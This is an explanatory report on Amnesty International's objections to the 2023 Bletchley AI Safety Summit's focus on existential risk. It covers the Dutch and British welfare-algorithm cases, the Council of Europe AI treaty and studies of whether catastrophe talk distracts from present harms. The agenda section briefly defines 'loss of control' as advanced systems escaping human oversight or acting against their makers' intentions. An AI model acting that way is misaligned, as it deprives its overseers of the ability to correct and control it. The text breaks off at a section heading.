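# Amnesty International's criticism of the 2023 AI Safety Summit and its focus on existential risk

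## What was the Bletchley summit, and why did civil society groups object to it?

The AI Safety Summit, hosted by the British government on 1 and 2 November 2023, was the first international government summit on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site. Ministers chose to focus on the most capable AI models and the large-scale harm they might do. Amnesty International, trade unions, digital rights campaigners and a number of academics objected to that choice. They argued that speculation about threats to humanity's existence was drawing attention away from the harm that AI systems in everyday use were already doing, for instance to workers dismissed by automated decisions or people living under biometric surveillance.

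### How the summit came about

The proposal for a British summit on AI dates from 2018, when a House of Lords committee suggested that London host a global meeting on the ethical deployment of AI. The committee had considered superintelligent machines but thought the technology's real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the idea returned five years later with a different focus. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, three of the leading AI developers, met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They discussed existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one the next month. The paper comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI,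 a research institute that was invited to the summit. It is not a hostile account, but it supports part of what critics later said about the companies' role in the event.

Sunak gave his own reasons at the Royal Society on 26 October, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He quoted a statement on extinction that hundreds of AI experts had signed, but said that nobody needed to be "losing sleep over" the danger and that some experts thought it would never arise. He argued that the worst outcomes still warranted attention because their consequences would be "incredibly serious", however unlikely they were, and because the developers themselves were warning of them. He also ruled out early legislation, saying that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate."

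### What the agenda covered and what it left out

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) set the summit's scope as "frontier AI", which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023, these were mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The summit also covered narrow systems, which do a single task or a small set of tasks, but only if they might have dangerous capabilities.

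The agenda centred on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that someone with bad intentions uses a model to help them do harm, such as mounting a cyberattack or developing a biological weapon. Loss of control means that advanced systems escape human oversight or act against their makers' intentions. Both are catastrophic risks, meaning they could cause very large-scale harm. Much of the agenda concerned harms that would not end humanity, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, though critics tended to describe all of it as existential.

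The officials left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to others. They wrote that this was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", which they considered "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's domestic policy. The processes they named included the work of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7. This was reasonable as diplomacy. Michael Frank, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, noted in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the existing dialogues either dealt mainly with other questions or consisted of advanced economies. China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria attended the Bletchley summit but did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights.

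The officials' argument was weaker on domestic policy. They pointed to the March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, in which ministers had left AI to existing regulators and asked them to regulate lightly. Other parts of government were therefore responsible for bias and discrimination, but none was preparing new laws on them.

### What the governments agreed

About 150 people attended, from governments, companies, universities and civil society. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration says the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It also says that "the protection of human rights", along with fairness, accountability, privacy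 and bias mitigation, "needs to be addressed", and calls all of these issues "critically important". It does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential".

The Declaration mentioned human rights, but only in its introductory part. The signatories' plan of action was an agenda for "addressing frontier AI risk", which called for shared scientific evidence about frontier models and national policies to keep them safe.

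One of the first day's eight roundtables, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute, did cover risks to society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) reports that participants discussed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", using "existential" for something other than human extinction. The session on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that the evidence could not rule one out for future models. Even Schaake's roundtable, however, covered only frontier AI. The software that lenders use to score applicants, or that police forces use to predict crime, is usually a narrow system, so it fell outside the discussion.

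The summit had practical results too. Governments and companies agreed on a plan to test the next generation of models before release. The countries backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and South Korea and France offered to host further summits. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test advanced models and study risks ranging, in Sunak's words, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. None of these measures was legally binding. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants wanted to put the voluntary commitments on a legal footing "in due course".

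### The ethics-versus-safety split

The argument over the agenda drew on an older dispute among people who study what can go wrong with AI. Those on the ethics side put present harms first. They fear that systems already in use reproduce and spread discrimination, and they rely on observable evidence of bias in data and models and of injuries from particular deployments. Those on the safety side put catastrophic risk from future systems first, so their evidence has to be more indirect. It includes philosophical argument from writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, technical work on systems that pursue the wrong goal, and extrapolation from the pace of progress. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, cited surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a better than 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035, and added that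 the surveys had their critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found the same contrast across 3,555 research papers, with one side focused on tangible harm and injustice and the other on anticipating risks from growing capabilities.

Each side also has a complaint about the other, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. One complaint, the distraction claim, is that a focus on improbable disasters takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now. In reply, some on the safety side object that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to act on. Mostly, though, the researchers ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify the papers in their collection, and counted 95.4% as not engaging with the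 other field at all and only 32 papers as trying to discredit it. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. That figure probably overstates the divide, because by their own keyword test about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both camps.

The quarrel became public in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The first work in its notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper by ethics researchers on the harms of large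 language models. Its authors objected in a statement on the site of DAIR, a research institute that one of them had founded, saying that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies who deploy it. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released the sentence that Sunak would later quote, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which goes on to compare that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The ethics side found it odd that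 people building the technology were also warning that it might kill everyone. Not everybody took a side. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, joined a counter-statement on AI's harms that summer, and VentureBeat, in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, quoted her working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

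### The letter from outside and the communique from inside

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the event "a missed opportunity". Three bodies coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions; Connected by Data, a campaign to give communities a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which defends digital rights. Amnesty International, which also made its own statements, signed the letter, as did Liberty, Privacy International and union federations from several continents. Computer Weekly's article *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* also listed signatories closer to the government, including a former chair of its AI Council.

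In the text that the TUC released, the signatories called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, from systems whose makers "now seek to shape the rules". They contrasted these risks with harms "felt in the here and now": dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans based on identity or postcode, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. The short letter gives no cases or figures for these harms. The signatories' one request was an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm.

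The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) has 46 entries under academia and civil society, most of them universities, research institutes and think tanks. Neither Amnesty nor any trade union was on the list. Companies and related bodies had about 40 entries, so the charge that big technology firms dominated the event looks overstated on a simple count. The government and its partners had also arranged 24 events beforehand, and its *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) reported that participants had raised bias, deepfakes and job losses there. But speaking at a workshop in October gave groups a much smaller role than attending the summit in November would have. Frank reported that most of the civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library instead, and he thought policymakers were underestimating how sceptical these groups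 had become.

In his Royal Society speech, Sunak included "clamping down on benefit fraudsters" in the public sector among the good things AI could do, but automated decisions about who receives social benefits were one of the critics' main concerns. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, made the critics' point at the US embassy on the summit's first day, when she asked whether an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm does not face something "existential for him".

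Some of the summit's guests also protested. On 1 November, seven organisations and five individual experts among them, including Schaake and Nelson, signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). The two groups of protesters overlapped, since the AI Now Institute, an American research group, signed this text and, according to the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, the outsiders' letter too.

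The attendees agreed with the outsiders about the guest list and conceded that they were only "a limited few". Their policy demands were far more specific. They wanted "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures", beginning with the enforcement of laws that already applied. They then wanted independent testing at every stage of a system's life, legal liability and redress when things go wrong, and powers for regulators to impose sanctions. Evidently with the new safety institutes in mind, they also asked that research meant to guide policy be free of industry influence, and that researchers study AI where people use it, not only in the laboratory.

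The attendees were also less dismissive of existential risks than the outsiders, who had called them remote and speculative. The attendees wrote only that the potential harms of frontier models "may have motivated the Summit" and asked governments to address "the full range of risks". That wording probably made it easier for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, to sign.

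Both groups nevertheless claimed that dealing with today's harms prepares society for tomorrow's, though neither argued for this at any length. The claim is persuasive for testing requirements, liability and a regulator with real powers, since these would apply to a model that can help design a pathogen as much as to a hiring tool. It is less persuasive for rules on predictive policing, which people may badly need but which would do little about a system that evades human control.

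## What did Amnesty argue, and what evidence did it have?

Amnesty International had signed the outsiders' letter, and it also made its own case in two short texts that week. Damini Satija, head of Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, which investigates automated systems, issued a statement on 1 November, shortly before the summit opened. After governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, her colleagues David Nolan and Hajira Maryam wrote an article for *The House*, a magazine about Westminster politics. PoliticsHome published it as *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*.

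Satija's statement exists in two versions. In the one issued by Amnesty International, she objected to "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" that came "at the expense of those experiencing the sharpest human rights impacts" of AI today. Amnesty International UK's version, *Sunak's AI Summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of the technology*, includes her objection to speculation but not the phrase beginning "at the expense of". In that version, she criticised the summit for speculating but did not explicitly say that the speculation distracted from AI's present harms.

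### Five claims

Nolan and Maryam made the distraction claim at greater length. They wrote that an "alarmist narrative" about a "Terminator-style rise of machines" had set the agenda instead of real-world harms. They also feared that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would study long-term risks "at the cost of present-day risks". Their evidence was the summit's agenda, which covered bias only in connection with frontier AI and so left out the simpler systems that welfare offices use. The agenda does not show that ministers would have acted on those systems if nobody had mentioned extinction.

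Amnesty also claimed that talk of existential risk serves the tech industry. Satija said the agenda "clearly favours the interests of the tech industry", and Nolan and Maryam complained of "heavy industry influence". They asked whether the summit was a distraction that gave developers "free rein" to "carry on unregulated", which was the closest they came to explaining what companies stood to gain. They did not name a company that had lobbied for the focus on catastrophe, or a law that the focus had prevented.

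Amnesty also called the existential threats speculative and contrasted them with harms that researchers had already documented. That contrast is fair, but neither text argues that catastrophe is improbable. Satija, Nolan and Maryam did not estimate the odds, discuss why some scientists were worried, or answer Sunak's argument for preparing for unlikely disasters. A reader could accept everything Amnesty wrote about present harms and still think governments should test frontier AI for dangerous capabilities.

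Nolan and Maryam also objected that the summit had shut out the people whom AI harms and the human rights groups that represent them. Finally, they argued that technical tests and voluntary pledges cannot replace rules that a court or regulator can enforce. They noted that the governments' plans relied on technical evaluations, and they wanted evaluators to measure a system's effects on human rights and society as well. They argued that even a good evaluation does not help victims unless the law forces the developer to act on the result.

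Amnesty welcomed some of what governments did that week. It was glad that the Declaration mentioned the "protection" and "enjoyment" of rights, but called this "mere lip service" because the signatories had not acknowledged their existing duties under international human rights law. It was warmer about President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week. It approved of many of the order's proposals, including standards for evaluating AI risks, and of its attention to housing, policing, healthcare and work. Amnesty evidently accepted testing AI systems, since it welcomed standards for doing so, but it objected to testing without legal consequences.

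### Who was in the room

Nolan and Maryam wrote, "No human rights groups were in the room." Taken literally, this was wrong. The UK government's list of confirmed participants includes the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, and the Centre for Democracy and Technology, an American organisation that defends civil liberties online. It also includes the African Union's African Commission on Human and People's Rights and the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental organisation that drew up the European Convention on Human Rights.

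Amnesty presumably meant something narrower. The African Commission and the Council of Europe are official bodies, and the two campaign groups specialise in technology. The list included no general human rights organisation like Amnesty, and no organisation of benefit claimants, migrants or disabled people. The second omission is more damaging to the organisers because these were the people Amnesty said AI was already hurting.

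Nolan and Maryam's other remarks about the guest list were only partly accurate. They described the civil society guests as mostly "UK-based think-tanks and academic representatives". Most were think tanks or universities, but fewer than a third of the entries in that category were British, and more were American. They also wrote that the list "overwhelmingly" consisted of a narrow section of the AI industry, but UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies, less than a third of the list.

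Amnesty had better support for its claim that only a few civil society groups were admitted. ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, likewise complained in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* that "very few" civil society representatives were taking part. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) lists both organisations as signatories. Even so, some attendees at Bletchley supported Amnesty's arguments. Those who signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's communique cited "a decade's worth of evidence" of harm and wrote that companies must not "mark their own homework".

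### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty's best evidence came from the Netherlands. Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% if their income is low. The state pays in advance and corrects the amount later, so an honest family can easily end up owing money. In 2013 the tax authorities, who ran the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to pick out applications that might be wrong. Amnesty described the model in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), relying mainly on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and on parliamentary papers.

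The model's builders compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. From this they derived several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points. An applicant's risk score was the total for all the factors that applied to their application, so applications scored higher the more they resembled those officials had judged incorrect. The model also adjusted itself over time without new instructions from programmers.

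Low-scoring applications were approved automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant, and the tax authorities suspended the applicants' payments during the review. The civil servant could label an application fraudulent but had no information about why the model had given it a high score.

One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The Dutch government told Amnesty that this did not use nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied, convincingly, that dividing applicants into Dutch and non-Dutch distinguishes them by nationality, even if the model did not use a person's specific foreign nationality. Amnesty accepted that a state may sometimes consider nationality when deciding who is entitled to a benefit, but objected to treating foreign nationality as a sign of error or dishonesty.

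Nobody knows exactly how many families suffered. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and the government had paid 19,000 of them at least €30,000 each. It had also compensated about 70,000 children. Some families went bankrupt or lost their homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Much of this harm came from the law and the officials who applied it. The government took a harsh approach to childcare benefit fraud from 2011, two years before the model existed. If a parent had forgotten a signature or paid part of the required contribution late, the tax authorities could reclaim all the benefit paid to that parent, often tens of thousands of euros. If they had labelled someone a fraudster and that person owed more than €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused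 to allow repayment in instalments. They were under pressure to seize enough money to cover the cost of the fraud operation. They also searched by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who held it.

Amnesty's researchers called the model a "small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and did not attribute all the harm to discrimination. The organisation's publicity was less careful. *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) presented the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents as a result of the algorithm's design. Satija's phrase in 2023, "the devastating consequences of a discriminatory AI system", gave the same impression.

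The model helped decide which families came under suspicion, partly by nationality, and the repayment rules then ruined many of them. If the tax authorities had chosen families at random under the same rules, they would still have ruined many people, though fewer of them would have been foreigners. Under lenient rules, the same model would still have been discriminatory but would have done much less harm. Satija also said in her statement that states adopt AI as a "technical fix" and that it often makes "punitive policies" worse, which fits this record better than her remark about consequences.

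The matter was still unsettled in the Netherlands in May 2026, when a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

### Benefit fraud in Britain

Satija's British example was much weaker. She said, without giving a source, that in an earlier experiment with such technology the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the British welfare system, had "targeted disabled individuals unfairly" with fraud investigations. The claim probably comes from a legal challenge that the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began in 2021 with Foxglove, a non-profit legal group. Local Government Lawyer identified the disputed system as the General Matching Service.

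The evidence at that time was testimony. In *secret algorithm targets disabled people unfairly for benefit probes* (2021), Foxglove reported the coalition's estimate that a "huge percentage" of its members had faced investigation, and described forms of more than 80 pages that repeated the same questions. DWP officials could not tell an MP what proportion of the people under investigation were disabled. The campaigners therefore had good reason to demand an explanation, but Satija stated their suspicion as fact.

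Foxglove withdrew the accusation after three years of enquiries. It wrote in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm was "not making decisions that result in disabled people being unfairly targeted". Caseworkers reviewed every case, and they received a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores. Foxglove still suspected that other DWP algorithms were treating disabled people unfairly.

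Better evidence has since appeared about the Universal Credit Advances model. Universal Credit is Britain's main working-age benefit, and an advance is money a new claimant can request before the first regular payment. The model scores these requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to an official, who decides whether to pay. It scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*.

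The DWP analysed the model's fairness internally in February 2024, three months after Satija spoke. Officials found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, Computer Weekly reported in *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department responded by promising to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

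*Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) uses data from April 2024 to March 2025 to calculate two ratios for each group. The first is the share of the group's requests that the model referred to an official, divided by the same share for a comparison group. The second is calculated in the same way from the share of the group's referrals that ended in a refusal, which the analysts counted as correct referrals. A ratio of 1 means that the share was the same for both groups.

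| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figures for foreign nationals support Amnesty's general worry. The model referred foreigners more than twice as often as Britons. Officials refused payment after about the same share of referrals in both groups, so the model was roughly as accurate for both, but a foreigner's request was more than twice as likely to lead to a mistaken referral. People aged 55 to 65 fared even worse, because the model referred them nearly three times as often as the comparison group and was wrong about them more often.

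The figures on disability appear to contradict what Satija had alleged. The model referred people who had reported an illness only about a third as often as other claimants. But a reported illness is not the same as a legal disability, and too few claimants had answered the department's equality questions for it to measure disability or race directly. The department's standard was also lenient. It counted the result for illness as good because both ratios were below 1, although the second ratio means that referrals of people with an illness were correct only about half as often as those of other claimants.

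The DWP judged that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It estimated that the model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. When an official approved a referred request, the claimant typically waited one extra day for the money. That delay is a small harm compared with what Dutch families went through, though the published figures do not cover people whose requests officials refused by mistake.

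The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for European citizens' rights in Britain, later looked into the disparity by nationality. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it reported that classified information from the department had satisfied it that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model", and it took no further action. This would be an important difference from the Dutch model, but the model could still be producing the disparity, because a model can single out foreigners through other facts associated with being foreign.

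After the summit, Amnesty did its own research on British welfare technology, which it published on 10 July 2025 (Amnesty International USA, *Government's Unchecked Use of Tech and AI Systems*, 2025). The researchers gathered evidence from 783 people between October 2024 and January 2025. They found that online applications and long telephone queues shut out disabled people, people in poverty and people with poor digital skills (Amnesty International UK, *DWP's 'unhealthy obsession' with AI discriminates against people with disabilities*). One claimant who could not afford a tablet said she received letters on her phone that she could not open. Amnesty also criticised how much personal data the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) collected, including health details and bank statements.

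This is serious evidence of hardship, but much of it concerns websites, forms and call centres more than AI. It does not show that a fraud algorithm singled out disabled people, so Amnesty was wrong to state this as fact in 2023. However, figures that the department had not yet published gave some support to Amnesty's broader suspicion of automated fraud detection.

### Binding rules and the Council of Europe treaty

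Amnesty wanted a human rights-based approach, which means judging and regulating technology by the duties of states and companies under international human rights law, with remedies for victims. Nolan and Maryam insisted that the rules be legally binding. They pointed to the Council of Europe's planned treaty on AI and human rights as a model, but accused some states, including Britain and the United States, of trying to weaken it by leaving out the private sector and adding "dangerous loopholes for national security".

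Five months after the summit, Amnesty's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024) called for the treaty to place direct obligations on private companies and to drop the blanket exemptions for national security, defence and research. Amnesty accepted that security might justify exceptions, but wanted states to show in each case that an exception was lawful, necessary and proportionate. It also asked for outright bans on several uses of AI, including predictive policing and public facial recognition. Nolan and Maryam had named facial recognition as a threat to the right to protest, but had not described a case.

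The Council of Europe adopted the treaty in May 2024 without the changes Amnesty wanted on companies and security. The final text (Council of Europe, 2024), which opened for signature that September, requires states to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each state must "address risks and impacts", but it can choose between applying the treaty's obligations to companies and taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare what those measures are. The treaty therefore covers companies to some extent, although Nolan and Maryam had feared it would leave them out entirely, and how strictly it binds them depends on the country.

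Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticised this arrangement as unclear, given how much AI private firms develop and deploy. CEDEM, a Ukrainian legal organisation, noted in *From Bold Statements to Practice* (2024) that the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly had also worried about loopholes. But CEDEM also thought the flexibility might persuade countries with large private technology sectors to join. The European Union has leaned towards the stricter option, with the European Commission (2025) proposing a declaration that would commit the EU to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies through its AI Act and other existing laws.

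The final treaty kept the security exemptions largely as Amnesty had feared. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although they are still expected to respect international human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. These exemptions matter for surveillance and weapons, but less for Amnesty's two welfare cases, because tax authorities and benefits departments are public bodies and the treaty's obligations would apply to them in full in any country that ratifies it.

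## Does concern about catastrophe push present harms aside?

Amnesty's distraction claim could apply to the public, researchers or governments, and it might well be true of only some of them. Nolan and Maryam were mainly worried about governments, but most of the direct evidence concerns the public, because members of the public are easier to study in experiments.

### The argument and its philosophical critics

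The claim that concern about catastrophe pushes present harms aside assumes that political time and attention are scarce. A summit lasts two days, a parliament passes few laws on technology in a session, and a minister recently praised for protecting humanity from AI may feel less pressure to fix a benefits algorithm. *Nature* made a broader case in a 2023 editorial. As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doomsday talk encourages countries to race one another for the technology and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate on regulation.

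Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, restate the argument formally. The first premise is that discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps executives who favour self-regulation to dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today.

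They reject both premises. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this better than talk of extinction does. They add that executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. Against the second premise, they argue that attention is not always zero-sum, and that someone who fears a catastrophe has good reason to want oversight of today's AI as well. They cite Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI* (2023), an early attempt to check the second premise against data, which found that Google searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown and that ethics organisations were still receiving money.

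Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim is "largely unsupported" but concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, which a colleague worried about loss of control might think useless.

Their reply is a good answer to the idea that talk of extinction must crowd out everything else, but it is weaker on whether this happened at Bletchley. They point out that politicians still acted on present harms, through President Biden's executive order and California's laws on deepfakes, but we can't tell from this how much more those politicians would have done without the talk of extinction. They also defend the summit's agenda by comparing it to climate conferences, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss. That defence has the same weakness as the officials' own, since Britain was planning no new laws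 on bias. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the reply, works for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 pause letter.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

The best evidence on public attention is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the responses.

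Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines affected these ratings. The researchers adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
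|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
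| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Only one result suggested that they distracted people from immediate harms. In the second study, readers of the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by almost half a point out of ten, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

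This is fairly strong evidence that a few frightening articles do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but it does not show what a year of such coverage would do. The participants could also give every risk a high score, whereas a government planning a summit has to leave something off the agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes was also careful, telling the University of Zurich's press office that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems.

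Campaigners who fear catastrophe may even do better by talking about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health.

### Two research fields of similar size

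One count of conference papers suggests that safety research has not reduced ethics research to a minor field. Roytburg and Miller, whose map of co-authorship showed how rarely the two camps work together, classified 2,874 papers from 2020 to 2025 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics, and 609 as a mix of the two. Their choice of venues raised the ethics count, since they included two conferences devoted largely to ethics.

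The links between the camps are fragile. Just 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between them, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations that stayed within a single camp rose from 83% to 91%. Communities this separate probably don't compete for the same researchers, though they may compete for the same grants. The study has no data on funding.

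### What happened to bias at the British institute

According to the UK government's summary, participants at the Bletchley summit said that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, and they wanted governments to tackle both with the same urgency. But the summit's practical results support Amnesty's criticism on this point, because they mostly concerned frontier risks. For present harms, the governments mainly welcomed work going on elsewhere.

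The AI Safety Institute was a partial exception, because its original remit included bias and misinformation. That remit lasted fifteen months, until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had succeeded Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted in the same press release that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. That may describe what the staff had been doing, but Sunak had promised a broader remit.

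Kyle said that his department was handling bias elsewhere. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for bias, and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely. He did not mention any new legal duty or any regulator with new powers. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for such harms, and he pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

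Nolan and Maryam had feared that the institute would neglect present-day risks. They were right about bias, but only partly right about the cause. Ministers wanted the institute to work on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also on fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) described the change as a turn towards defence and national security. Loss of control stayed on the list, since Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. Still, national security and crime seem to have displaced bias more than fears of extinction did.

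### Paris and New Delhi

The later summits offer a rough test of the claim that concern about existential risk distracted governments from human rights. If it did, rights should have received more attention once governments dropped existential risk.

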